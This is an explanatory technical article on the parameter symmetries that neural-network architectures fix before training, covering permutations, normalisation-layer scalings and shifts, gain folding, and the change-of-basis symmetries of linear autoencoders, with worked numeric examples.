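# Parameter symmetries that a neural network's architecture fixes before training

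## What a parameter symmetry is, and which ones hold at every setting of the weights

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Usually, many different settings of the weights give exactly the same output for every input. A parameter symmetry is a rule for moving between such settings. The best-known example, which Robert Hecht-Nielsen described in 1990, is to swap two neurons together with all their connections. Some of these rules follow from the network's design alone, so we can write them down before training starts. Other ways of changing the weights without changing the outputs exist only because of the particular weights that training produced.

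### Weights, layers and functions

A layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W₁, adds a bias vector b₁, and applies a nonlinear function σ, the activation, to each coordinate of the result. In a small network, a second layer then produces the output, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Each coordinate of σ(W₁x + b₁) is a hidden neuron, whose incoming weights form a row of W₁ and outgoing weights a column of W₂. A common activation is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron "fires" when the input to its ReLU is positive.

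The parameter-function map sends each setting θ of a network's weights and biases to the function the network then computes. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) call this the realization map, and call the set of all settings that give a particular function the fibre of that function. If the map were one-to-one, every fibre would be a single point.

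The smallest counterexample is f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, which has two weights and no activation. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−4, −1.5) all compute 6x, as does every other point on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 6. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can therefore recover the product of the weights but not the individual weights.

### The parts of a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, contain many products of this kind. Text enters as tokens (words or fragments of words), and an embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at each position. A series of blocks then updates the stream. Each block has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each sublayer takes its input from the stream and adds its output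 to it.

In the "pre-norm" arrangement, a normalisation step comes before each sublayer. It brings the vector to a standard scale, then usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called the gain.

Attention moves information between positions. In an attention head, three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn the normalised vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, which the head uses as weights to average the values. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back into the stream.

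The MLP is the two-layer network from above, applied separately at each position. After the last block and a final normalisation, the unembedding matrix produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The embedding, W_O and the MLP's second matrix add to the stream, so they are writing matrices. W_Q, W_K, W_V, the MLP's first matrix and the unembedding are reading matrices. GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, has 768 coordinates in the stream, 64 in each of a head's query, key and value vectors, and 3,072 hidden neurons in each MLP (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026, *Interfaces and Modules*).

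### Groups, actions and orbits

Replacing (w₁, w₂) by (c·w₁, w₂/c), for any nonzero number c, keeps the pair on the hyperbola. The possible values of c form a group. A group is a set with a way of combining any two members to get a member of the set. How a longer combination is bracketed doesn't affect the result, one member (the identity) leaves any member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The nonzero numbers meet these conditions under multiplication, with 1 as the identity and 1/c as the inverse of c.

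A group acts on the weights when each member g turns any setting θ into another setting g·θ, in a way that respects the group: the identity leaves θ alone, and applying two members in turn has the same effect as applying their combination once. Scaling by 2 and then by 3 is scaling by 6. A functional symmetry, in the definition that Zhao and colleagues give, is a group action with

f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every g in the group, every θ and every input x.

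For the two-weight network the check takes one line: (w₂/c)·(c·w₁)·x = w₂·w₁·x.

The orbit of a setting is the set of all settings the group can carry it to. The nonzero scalings carry (2, 3) to every point on the hyperbola, while the positive ones carry it only to points on the branch through (2, 3). Under all nonzero scalings, then, the orbit is the same as the fibre of the function 6x. The fibre of the zero function consists of both axes, since either weight may be zero. It contains more than one orbit, because no scaling carries (3, 0) to (0, 3), or either of them to (0, 0). The symmetry therefore accounts for only part of the redundancy in this fibre, and the rest comes from a weight being zero.

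GL(n), one of three groups that recur throughout the subject, consists of the invertible n-by-n matrices. In a linear network W₂W₁x with n hidden coordinates, replacing W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂g⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged for any g in GL(n). For example, when n = 2, g might add the second hidden coordinate to the first, and g⁻¹ then subtracts it before W₂ is applied.

O(n) consists of the rotations and reflections, which are the members of GL(n) that preserve lengths. For example, O(2) includes a quarter turn of the plane but not a stretch along one axis. Some specialised networks use an activation that rescales a whole vector according to its length, and Zhao and colleagues list O(n) as the symmetry for these networks.

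S_n is the group of reorderings of n items. It has n! members, so S₃ has six. Written as matrices of zeros and ones, the reorderings belong to O(n). An ordinary activation applies the same function to each coordinate separately, so reordering the coordinates before or after it gives the same result. A general rotation mixes coordinates, so it usually gives different results before and after the activation. Reordering the hidden neurons, along with their weights, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for any such activation, but most of GL(n) is no longer a symmetry once there is a nonlinearity between the two matrices.

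### The same function or only the same loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. A functional symmetry leaves the loss unchanged as long as the loss depends on the weights only through the outputs. Weight decay, which is commonly added to the loss, violates this condition because it penalises the sum of squared weights. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) compute the same function, but their penalties are proportional to 13 and 37. Rotations in O(n) do not change the sum of squares, so they remain symmetries of the loss under weight decay.

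The converse fails more badly. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a network Wx with a loss that depends only on dot products between the outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating W rotates every output but preserves every dot product, so the loss stays the same even though the function changes.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a more everyday version of the problem, in which two networks make different mistakes but reach the same average loss. To rule this out, they propose a "behavioral loss", which is the squared difference between the outputs of a fixed reference network and those of the network with altered weights, averaged over the training data. It is zero when the outputs are identical on every training example. This condition is stricter than equal loss but weaker than identical outputs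 on all possible inputs.

A parameter symmetry changes only the weights. In some other symmetries, a change in the weights compensates for a change in the input or output space. *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) calls these "absorbed". For example, in f(x) = w·x, flipping the signs of x and w together leaves the output unchanged, but flipping the sign of w alone gives a different function.

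### Every weight setting and every input

A redundancy belongs to the architecture only if the defining equation holds for every θ and every x. The scaling of (w₁, w₂) meets both conditions, because c and 1/c cancel for any weights and input.

Now take a single ReLU neuron, f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x + b). Multiplying w and b by a positive c and dividing v by c also passes the test, since ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c. But suppose that w = 1, b = −5, and all inputs lie between −1 and 1. The ReLU's input is then between −6 and −4, so the neuron never fires and changing v has no effect on the output. Changing v still fails the test on inputs, because the neuron would fire at x = 6. It also fails the test on weights, because with w = 7 the neuron fires at x = 1. If w = 0 and b = −5, the neuron doesn't fire on any possible input, so changing v passes the test on inputs but still fails the test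 on weights.

Read literally, the definition also admits a patched rule: "if w is zero and b is negative, add any amount to v; otherwise do nothing". This rule doesn't change the function at any θ or x. To exclude it, the definition must require a single formula that applies everywhere, with no conditions on the values of the weights. Zhao and colleagues mention linearity and smoothness as restrictions one may impose. Linearity is enough here because it excludes the patched rule but keeps the rescalings, basis changes and reorderings above, which are all linear in the weights.

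Kozyra and Bronstein make the same distinction between "universal" and "accidental" symmetries, and their compiler finds some of the universal ones. It traces a model written in PyTorch, a neural network library, and works out which sets of coordinates can be reordered independently, without reading the values of the weights. For GPT-2 Small it finds 301 such sets: one for the residual stream, two for each of the 144 attention heads, and one for each of the 12 MLPs. The compiler deliberately covers only reorderings, not continuous symmetries. It also doesn't look for accidental symmetries, because finding them would require reading the weights.

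### How singular learning theory sorts redundancy

Much of the vocabulary for this distinction comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which different parameter settings can compute the same function. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures a model's effective number of parameters.

In a 2021 master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, Liam Carroll completely worked out one small case, two-layer ReLU networks with two inputs and one output. Carroll asked which weight settings compute the same function as a given network that has no superfluous neurons. The graph of such a function consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. The function determines where the creases are, so any network that computes it must have neurons whose outputs bend along the same lines.

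When both networks have equally many neurons, three kinds of redundancy remain. Positive rescaling and reordering are always available. The third, orientation reversal, works only when the slopes of the reversed neurons add up to zero. For example, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 equals ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1) for every x, so both neurons, with slopes 1 and −1, can be reversed if the final bias changes from 2 to 0. With slopes 1 and −2, the reversal would leave behind a multiple of x that no change in bias can cancel. A network with more neurons than it needs has further freedom, because each spare neuron is either constant or shares its crease with another neuron.

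Drawing on that thesis, Jesse Hoogland's essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* named the two classes "generic" and "non-generic". Generic symmetries come with the architecture and are always present. Hoogland includes the permutations, the scalings around ReLUs and layer normalisation, and a change of basis in the residual stream by any invertible matrix, though not every invertible matrix works in a transformer with normalisation layers. Non-generic symmetries depend on the weights, and training can create or destroy them. Hoogland finds the generic ones "aren't actually all that interesting". That is a reasonable view for an essay about why trained networks generalise, because a redundancy common to all solutions does little to explain why training favours one of them. But anyone who compares two models weight by weight, or averages their weights, has to deal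 with the generic symmetries first.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, a benchmark for algorithms that sample weights near a trained solution, turned the names into two lists, which they describe as far from exhaustive. The global list has the invertible matrices between the layers of a linear network, the ReLU and normalisation scalings, permutations, and sign flips (which need an activation such as tanh, where a reversed input gives a reversed output). The other list holds the solution-dependent degeneracies:

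- A silent neuron, one that never fires on the data, leaves its outgoing weights free, and its incoming weights as well for as long as it stays silent.
- Always-active neurons behave linearly, so a set of them allows the basis changes of a linear network while they all remain active.
- Duplicate neurons, with identical incoming weights, affect the output only through the sum of their outgoing weights.
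- A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights.
- If a product of weight matrices has low rank, some directions never get through to the output, and changes to one matrix that act only along those directions need no compensation in the others.

Duplicate neurons are rare, but they help explain how the loss landscapes of narrow and wide networks are related. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports an "embedding principle", which says that the loss landscape of a wide network contains the critical points (places where the loss has zero slope) of all narrower ones. The simplest way to see how a narrow network fits inside a wider one is to copy a neuron and split its outgoing weight between the two copies.

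Bushnaq and colleagues study the second class, starting from the data. They set aside the redundancy in the product W_O·W_V because it is already known and depends on the architecture, and look for additional degeneracy in trained networks. They find three sources: linear dependence among a layer's activations, linear dependence among the gradients passed back to it, and ReLUs that fire on the same subset of the data. Silent neurons are an example of the first.

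Both classes can occur in one pair of matrices. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) considers an attention head whose scores depend on two matrices A and B, each with k columns, only through the product ABᵀ. Every member of GL(k) gives a change of basis that leaves this product unchanged, whatever A and B are. When both matrices have full rank, these basis changes give k² independent directions of movement, and no other small change leaves the product fixed to first order. If either matrix has lower rank, other such changes can exist. The two-weight network is a smaller example. Away from (0, 0), the only direction that leaves the output unchanged is along the scaling orbit. At (0, 0), scaling moves neither weight, but either weight can change on its own without affecting the output.

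Papers differ on whether to call parameter symmetries "gauge" symmetries. *Symmetries and Singularities* borrows the term from physics for the GL(k) redundancy, while *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* considers parameter symmetries closer to the global symmetries of disordered systems than to gauge symmetries in the strict sense. The algebra is the same whichever term is used.

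The term "generic" is more likely to mislead. Hoogland applies it to symmetries, but algebraists apply it to weight settings, where it means "almost every". *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) explains that almost all fibres of an algebraic map resemble one another, at least over the complex numbers, and their common form is called the generic fibre. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) proves that the generic fibre is finite for certain networks with polynomial activations, which means that almost every weight setting shares its function with only finitely many others. It also notes that networks with a pure power as activation have infinite generic fibres, because each neuron can be rescaled. The two usages agree for these networks, since a continuous symmetry of the architecture appears at almost every setting.

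They do not agree in general, as the silent neuron shows. With inputs between −1 and 1, the neuron with w = 1 and b = −5 stays silent after any small change to w and b, so settings like it fill a region of weight space with positive volume. These settings are therefore not exceptional in the algebraists' sense, but the freedom to change v at them is still not a symmetry of the architecture.

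## Deriving the symmetries of normalisation layers

A normalisation layer discards some information about its input, such as the size of a vector or the average of its entries. If a change to the preceding weights alters only what the layer discards, the output stays the same for any weights and any input, so the change is an architectural symmetry, apart from a small correction from a constant in the formulas. Zhao and colleagues derive the symmetry of one of these layers, batch norm, and remark that others often have "scaling symmetry of similar forms". The forms differ in which weights must be scaled by the same factor, and some layers also cancel shifts.

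### Five normalisation formulas

Let a = Wx be the output of a weight matrix W, so that aᵢ is the dot product of row wᵢ with the input x. Each aᵢ belongs to one channel, which is a neuron in a plain network or, in a convolutional network, one of the small filters that slide over an image. Let gᵢ and bᵢ be the learned gain and bias, and let ε be a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.

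- Batch norm: yᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ − μᵢ)/√(σᵢ² + ε) + bᵢ, where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of aᵢ over the examples in a mini-batch, the small set of examples used for one training step.
- Layer norm: yᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + bᵢ, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance over all the channels of a single example.
- RMS norm: yᵢ = gᵢaᵢ/√(r² + ε), where r² is the average of the squares of all the channels of a single example. Some versions also add a bias.
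- Group norm: the layer norm formula, with a separate mean and variance for each group of channels.
- Weight norm: yᵢ = gᵢ(wᵢ·x)/‖wᵢ‖ + bᵢ, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the row wᵢ.

Batch norm came first, and Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) used it in *Batch Normalization* to speed up the training of image classifiers. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) computed the statistics from a single example in *Layer Normalization*, so that the layer would work with any batch size and on sequences of varying length. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) stopped subtracting the mean in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* to save computation.

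### What each layer cancels

Every layer on this list except weight norm computes its statistics over a set of numbers. Multiplying the whole set by a positive c multiplies the standard deviation and the root mean square by c, so c cancels in the division (if ε is negligible). Adding the same t to the whole set raises the mean by t and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so t cancels in the subtraction, provided the layer subtracts a mean. To find each layer's symmetries, we therefore look for changes to W that have one of these two effects on a whole set. *AdamP* (2020) makes the scaling argument for statistics over any choice of axes.

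The vector (1, 2, 3) has mean 2 and variance 2/3, so layer norm without gain or bias gives (−1, 0, 1)/0.816, or about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Multiplying the vector by 10 gives (10, 20, 30), with mean 20 and standard deviation 8.16, and layer norm gives the same output. Adding 5 to each entry of the original vector gives (6, 7, 8), which also differs from its mean by (−1, 0, 1), so the output is again the same. RMS norm divides (1, 2, 3) by 2.16 and gives (0.46, 0.93, 1.39). It gives the same output for (10, 20, 30), but for (6, 7, 8) it gives (0.85, 0.99, 1.14).

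Batch norm treats each channel separately. Multiplying row wᵢ by c multiplies aᵢ by c for every example in the batch, so each row of W has its own free positive scale. Batch norm also cancels any bias added to aᵢ beforehand, which is why Ioffe and Szegedy leave that bias out and let bᵢ take its place. They point out that if a training step treats the batch mean as a constant while updating such a bias, the bias can grow indefinitely without changing the loss. Adding a vector to wᵢ, however, changes aᵢ by an amount that varies from example to example, and subtracting the mean removes only the average of that amount.

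Rescaling the weights alone before batch normalisation leaves the output unchanged only if the scale is positive. Ioffe and Szegedy write the symmetry as BN(Wu) = BN((aW)u) "for a scalar a", but a negative a reverses the sign of the normalised output, because the centred input changes sign and the standard deviation does not. Reversing the sign of the gain as well restores the original function.

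In batch norm, the output for one example depends on the rest of the batch, so a symmetry that holds for "every input" has to hold for every batch. After training, the layer normally uses a stored mean and variance instead, so it becomes a fixed linear map plus a constant. Doubling wᵢ in a finished model therefore leaves the output unchanged only if one also doubles the stored mean and quadruples the stored variance.

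For layer norm, the set is all the channels of one example, so the rows of W can't have separate scales. Multiplying only the first row by 10 would turn (1, 2, 3) into (10, 2, 3), which layer norm maps to about (1.40, −0.84, −0.56). What does cancel, as Ba and colleagues show, is the change

W → cW + 1γᵀ,

where c is positive, 1 is a column of ones and γ is any vector with as many entries as x. This multiplies the whole matrix by c and then adds γ to every row. Each channel rises by the same amount γ·x, and layer norm subtracts it again. If a bias sits between W and the layer norm, it has to share the scale c, and adding one number to all of its entries has no effect.

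*New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) describes this geometrically. Layer norm is equivalent to subtracting the average row of W from every row, multiplying by x, and rescaling the result onto a sphere of fixed radius. This discards the average row and the result's original distance from the centre. Hitchcock and Hoogland say more loosely that the outputs of batch and layer norm don't change when their inputs "pass through the same affine map" (a linear map plus a constant). This is true only if the map multiplies all the numbers that are normalised together by the same positive factor and adds the same constant to each.

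RMS norm keeps layer norm's symmetry under scaling a whole weight matrix by one factor, but loses its shift symmetry. Zhang and Sennrich also tried estimating the root mean square from only the first 6.25% of the entries in the vector being normalised. Multiplying the matrix by c also multiplies this estimate by c, so the scaling symmetry still holds.

Zhang and Sennrich hypothesised that layer norm works because of its scaling invariance and doesn't need its shift invariance. In one English–German translation test, a model without normalisation scored 21.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The model scored 22.6 with layer norm and 22.4 with RMS norm. Dividing by the vector's Euclidean length differs from RMS norm only by a constant factor and has the same symmetries, but the model scored 20.7 with it. The symmetries of a normalisation layer therefore don't determine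 how well a network trains with it.

In a fully connected layer, group norm has one scale symmetry and one shift symmetry for each group. In a convolutional network, its statistics also run over the positions in the image. Adding the same filter to every filter in a group then changes the outputs by an amount that varies with position, so subtracting the mean no longer removes the change. Only a constant added to all the group's biases still cancels. *Normalization Is Dead, Long Live Normalization!* (Hoedt, Hochreiter and Klambauer, 2022) also describes instance norm, which takes statistics over the positions in a single channel of a single image. By the same reasoning, each of its channels has its own scale symmetry.

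Weight norm's scale symmetry doesn't depend on the data, because the c in c·wᵢ cancels against the c in ‖c·wᵢ‖. Spectral normalisation, which Hoedt and colleagues describe, also acts on the weights, but it divides a whole matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value (the largest factor by which it stretches any vector), so it has one scale per matrix. Weight standardisation, which *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) discusses, centres and rescales each row, so it cancels a scale for each row and a constant added to all of that row's entries. Layer norm's shift instead adds the same vector to every row.

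| Layer | Positive scales that cancel | Shifts that cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Batch norm | One for each row of W | Any bias added before the layer |
| Layer norm | One for W and its bias together | The same vector added to every row; the same number added to every bias |
| RMS norm | One for W and its bias together | None |
| Group norm, fully connected | One for each group of rows and their biases | As for layer norm, within each group |
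| Weight norm | One for each row of W | None |

### Trading gains and biases against the next weights

Further symmetries lie on the other side of the layer. Write x̂ for the normalised vector before the gain and bias, and suppose that the next operation is a matrix A with a bias q, as in a pre-norm transformer. Its output is

A(g⊙x̂ + b) + q = (A·diag(g))x̂ + (Ab + q),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The function depends on the gain only through A·diag(g), and on the two biases only through Ab + q.

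The parameters can therefore change in two ways without changing the function the network computes. The first is to multiply gᵢ and bᵢ by any nonzero number s and divide column i of A by s. The second is to add any vector t to b and subtract At from q. If several matrices take the same normalised vector as input, as W_Q, W_K and W_V do in attention, all of them need the compensating change.

Folding uses this freedom to set every gain to one and every bias to zero. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023) begin their analysis this way in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, since the gain and bias form a linear map that the next linear layer can absorb. Folding can't be reversed if a gain gᵢ is zero, because column i of A·diag(g) is then zero whatever column i of A was. The freedom to change column i of A is a solution-dependent degeneracy, because it exists only where the gain is zero.

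The trade is more limited when an activation comes between the normalisation and the next matrix, as it does when batch norm is placed where Ioffe and Szegedy put it. If the activation is a ReLU, s must be positive, and a later bias can't in general make up for a change in b, because the effect of b depends on whether the ReLU's input is positive.

### The idle direction after layer norm

Layer norm subtracts the mean, so the entries of x̂ add up to zero. If one row of the next matrix is (4, 5, 9), its product with x̂ = (−1.22, 0, 1.22) is about 6.12. Adding 1 to each entry of the row gives (5, 6, 10), and the product is unchanged because the added terms are −1.22 + 0 + 1.22 = 0.

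The same holds for every row of the matrix, with a different number added to each if one likes:

(A + u1ᵀ)x̂ = Ax̂ + u(1ᵀx̂) = Ax̂,

for any vector u with as many entries as A has rows. The direction 1 in the input space of A is idle, since x̂ never has a component along it. A matrix with m rows therefore has m redundant dimensions, one for each entry of u.

Layer norm forces its outputs before the gain to sum to zero for every possible input, so this redundancy meets the definition of an architectural symmetry, although Chun (2026), in *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, attributes it to the shape of the data and distinguishes it from the symmetries of the weight space. Chun proves that, for a single linear layer with squared loss, the redundancy lowers the learning coefficient by m/2. RMS norm does not create this redundancy, because its outputs before the gain lie on a sphere around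 the origin. The sphere contains points along every coordinate axis, and no nonzero weight row gives zero on all of them.

The derivation assumes that the layer norm has no gain or bias, or that they have already been folded into the next layer. If the gain has not been folded in and all its entries are nonzero, the symmetry remains, but one adds multiples of (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d) to the rows of A instead of multiples of (1, …, 1).

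A bias can cause a bigger problem. With b = (1, 0, 0), the example vector becomes (−0.22, 0, 1.22), whose entries add up to 1. The row (4, 5, 9) now gives 10.12 and the row (5, 6, 10) gives 11.12. If the next layer has its own bias q, lowering it by 1 restores the output. In general, changing A to A + u1ᵀ requires subtracting (b₁ + … + b_d)u from q. Without q, changing A in this way changes the function unless the entries of b add up to zero. This problem is likely to arise with an unembedding matrix that has no bias. Changing b can sometimes restore the output, but the required change depends on the weights and affects every other matrix that takes input from the same layer.

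Chun states the condition for any data confined to a flat surface, where some fixed weighted sum of the coordinates always equals a constant. If the constant is zero, the weights of a purely linear layer can change in some directions without affecting its output. If the constant isn't zero, the layer also needs a free bias to cancel the shift that these weight changes cause in the output. This is the case for softmax outputs, whose entries always add up to one.

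### Rewriting layer norm as RMS norm

Subtracting the mean from x = (1, 2, 3) gives (−1, 0, 1), whose root mean square is 0.816, the standard deviation of the original vector. Layer norm is therefore mean subtraction followed by RMS norm. In matrix form, let P = I − 11ᵀ/d, where I is the identity matrix and d is the number of entries in x. Then Px is x minus its mean, and

LayerNorm(x) = RMSNorm(Px).

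This is exact even with ε in the formulas, as long as both layers use the same ε, because the average square of Px is the variance of x.

Jiang and colleagues use this identity to remove mean subtraction from a pre-norm transformer. Because the residual stream is a sum and P is linear, subtracting the mean from the stream is the same as subtracting it from each term. One can therefore do the subtraction once, in the weights:

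1. Subtract from each token embedding the average of its own entries, and do the same for position embeddings if the model has them.
2. Replace every other writing matrix A_o by PA_o, which subtracts from each column its own average, and subtract from each output bias the average of its entries.
3. Replace every layer norm by RMS norm.

After the first two changes, every term in the sum has mean zero, so the stream does too. The third change then makes no difference, because layer norm and RMS norm agree on vectors with mean zero. The argument requires that everything that reads the stream applies a layer norm first, as in a pre-norm transformer.

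The rewriting also reveals a symmetry of the original model. Adding the same row vector to every row of a writing matrix adds a multiple of the all-ones vector 1 to the stream, which every later layer norm removes. Each writing matrix can be shifted independently in this way, because the shifts from different sublayers sum to another multiple of 1.

A stream with mean zero has one redundant coordinate. The last entry is minus the sum of the others, so (−1, 0) is enough to recover (−1, 0, 1). The idle direction also makes the last column of each reading matrix unnecessary, because setting u to minus that column zeroes the column without changing the output. A layer-norm transformer of width d is therefore equivalent to one of width d − 1 with a suitably modified RMS norm, which Jiang and colleagues call CRMSNorm. For GPT-2 Small, this would mean 767 coordinates instead of 768.

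Jiang and colleagues measured only a small saving, averaging 3% of running time across a range of image transformers. In the larger GPT-3 configurations, normalisation takes less than 1% of running time. Removing a coordinate can even slow a model down, because graphics processors handle some vector lengths badly. They ran these speed tests on dummy data without pretrained weights, so the algebra, not the experiments, supports the claim of equivalence.

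The conversion doesn't generally work in reverse. An ordinary RMS-norm model such as LLaMA doesn't keep the mean of its residual stream at zero, so replacing its RMS norms with layer norms would generally change the function. Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, can also make the mean nonzero when it acts on a sublayer's output, so the mean has to be subtracted again after it. Dropout is switched off when the finished model runs, so the conversion still works there. The conversion removes an obstacle to rotating the residual stream, because mean subtraction singles out the direction 1, while RMS norm without a gain treats all directions alike.

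### Why the position of the normalisation matters

The scale of W is free only if the normalisation acts on W's output, with nothing else added in between. Ba and colleagues note that normalising only the input to W does not make the model invariant to rescaling W. In a pre-norm transformer, the reading matrices have only their input normalised. Doubling W_Q therefore doubles the attention scores before the softmax, and no normalisation undoes this.

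A normalisation follows a writing matrix, but the residual stream first adds other terms to the matrix's output. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the embedding contributes (3, 0) and one sublayer adds (0, 4). RMS norm turns the sum (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). If the sublayer's output doubles, the sum becomes (3, 8) and RMS norm gives (0.50, 1.32), so the function changes. If both terms double, the sum becomes (6, 8) and RMS norm gives (0.85, 1.13) again.

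Applying this symmetry to a whole model means multiplying all the embeddings, all the other writing matrices and their output biases by the same positive c. The first sublayer then reads a residual stream c times as large, which its normalisation brings back to the original size. The rest of the sublayer computes the same values as before, except that its rescaled writing matrix and bias add c times the old output to the stream. The stream therefore stays c times the original at every later sublayer and at the final normalisation. This gives the residual stream a single scale for the whole model rather than one for each matrix. If a model uses the same matrix as embedding and unembedding, the logits would also grow by a factor of c, but dividing the gain and bias of the final normalisation by c prevents this.

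Other arrangements have more scales. The original transformer was "post-norm", meaning that it normalised the sum x + F(x) after each sublayer F and passed the result on as the new stream. One can multiply the gain and bias of one normalisation by c, divide the matrices applied to its output by c, and multiply the next sublayer's output matrix and its bias by c. Both terms of the next sum are then multiplied by c, and the following normalisation cancels this factor. Each sublayer between two normalisations therefore has its own scale.

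*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) examines Peri-LN, which normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer before adding the output to the stream. A writing matrix can once more be rescaled on its own without changing the network's function. For the MLP, the paper shows that a term measuring the sublayer's sensitivity to its input doesn't change when the two weight matrices are rescaled.

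Theoretical work on training often assumes that the loss L satisfies L(cW) = L(W) for every matrix it studies. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) makes this assumption for networks with many normalisation layers, including pre-norm transformers, but calls it a "strong idealisation" and lists biases, weight decay, residual connections and the last unnormalised layer as exceptions. The residual connection is a serious exception in a pre-norm transformer, because the assumption is close to true for a writing matrix only if the matrix's output dominates the residual stream or is too small to matter. There is no algebraic reason to expect the assumption to hold for a reading matrix.

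### How exact the symmetries are

The constant ε makes the scaling symmetries approximate. In layer norm, multiplying a by c turns the denominator into √(c²σ² + ε) = c√(σ² + ε/c²), which has the same effect as leaving a alone and dividing ε by c². With ε = 0.00001, a common choice, multiplying (1, 2, 3) by 10 changes the output by only about seven parts in a million. Dividing the vector by 1,000 instead makes its variance much smaller than ε, and layer norm gives about (−0.31, 0, 0.31), a quarter of the usual result. *Rotational Equilibrium* claims scale invariance for batch norm only when ε is small enough to ignore. Setting ε to zero would make the scaling symmetry exact, except when all the entries are equal and the formula divides by zero.

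Adding ε does not affect the other symmetries. The shifts cancel before the division, the gains and biases come after it, and the entries of x̂ still add up to zero. Weight norm, as written above, has no ε, so its scaling is exact for every nonzero row.

Weight decay doesn't change these identities, but its penalty can differ between points on the same orbit. When a matrix has a free scale, shrinking it lowers the penalty without changing the function, until the matrix is small enough for ε to have a noticeable effect. Along the idle direction, the penalty is lowest where each row of A sums to zero.

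Rounding also affects these symmetries, especially under shifts. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 100 million to (1, 2, 3) gives three equal numbers, and layer norm returns zeros instead of (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Scaling by a power of two normally causes no rounding, because it changes only each number's exponent. A numerical test of these symmetries should therefore use moderate shifts and allow a small tolerance. If it also scales by powers of two, any discrepancy in the scaling test is mostly due to ε.

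## Finding free bases in encoders, decoders and the residual stream

A normalisation layer cancels some weight changes because it discards information. Two consecutive matrices allow other changes without discarding any, because the first can give its output in new coordinates as long as the second converts them back.

### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

The change of basis in a linear network W₂W₁x works wherever a matrix A produces a vector z with k coordinates and a matrix B takes z as its input. For any g in GL(k), replacing A by gA and B by Bg⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged. If A has a bias, it must also be multiplied by g. If several matrices add to z or take it as input, the same change applies to all of them, with g on the left of each matrix that adds to z and g⁻¹ on the right of each that takes z as input. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes this freedom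 in deep linear networks, where every hidden layer has its own g.

The same idea also works with an operation σ between the two matrices if some fixed invertible matrix h satisfies σ(gz) = hσ(z) for every z. B can then undo h instead of g. Zhao and colleagues state this as a general proposition. For most activations, few matrices g meet the condition.

### A linear encoder and decoder

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder W₁ maps an input x to a code with k entries, and its decoder W₂ maps the code back. Without an activation function, the reconstruction is W₂W₁x, so the architecture has the symmetry group GL(k).

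For an example with k = 2, write each matrix row by row, with a semicolon between rows:

- W₁ = [1 2; 0 1] and W₂ = [3 0; 1 1]
- g = [2 1; 1 1] and g⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]
- gW₁ = [2 5; 1 3] and W₂g⁻¹ = [3 −3; 0 1]

The old and new pairs both have the product [3 6; 1 3]. The old encoder turns the input (1, 1) into the code (3, 1) and the new one turns it into (7, 4), but both decoders return (9, 4).

*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) explains that training a linear autoencoder to minimise squared reconstruction error finds the space spanned by the top k principal directions, the directions in which the data vary most. It can't find the directions themselves, because any k independent vectors in that space reconstruct the data equally well. Even the angles between codes are arbitrary. The matrix g above maps the perpendicular codes (1, 0) and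 (0, 1) to (2, 1) and (1, 1), which are only 18 degrees apart.

### What shrinks the group

Weight decay (an L2 penalty) on both matrices shrinks the group. In the example, the squared entries add up to 17 for the old pair and 58 for the new one, so g is no longer a symmetry of the penalised loss. To preserve the penalty for every encoder, a matrix must preserve the length of every column the encoder could have, so it must belong to O(k). A quarter turn of the code gives the encoder [0 −1; 1 2] and the decoder [0 3; −1 1], which have the same product as before and whose squared entries again add up to 17. Kunin and colleagues point out that penalising the product W₂W₁ instead of each matrix separately leaves all of GL(k) in place.

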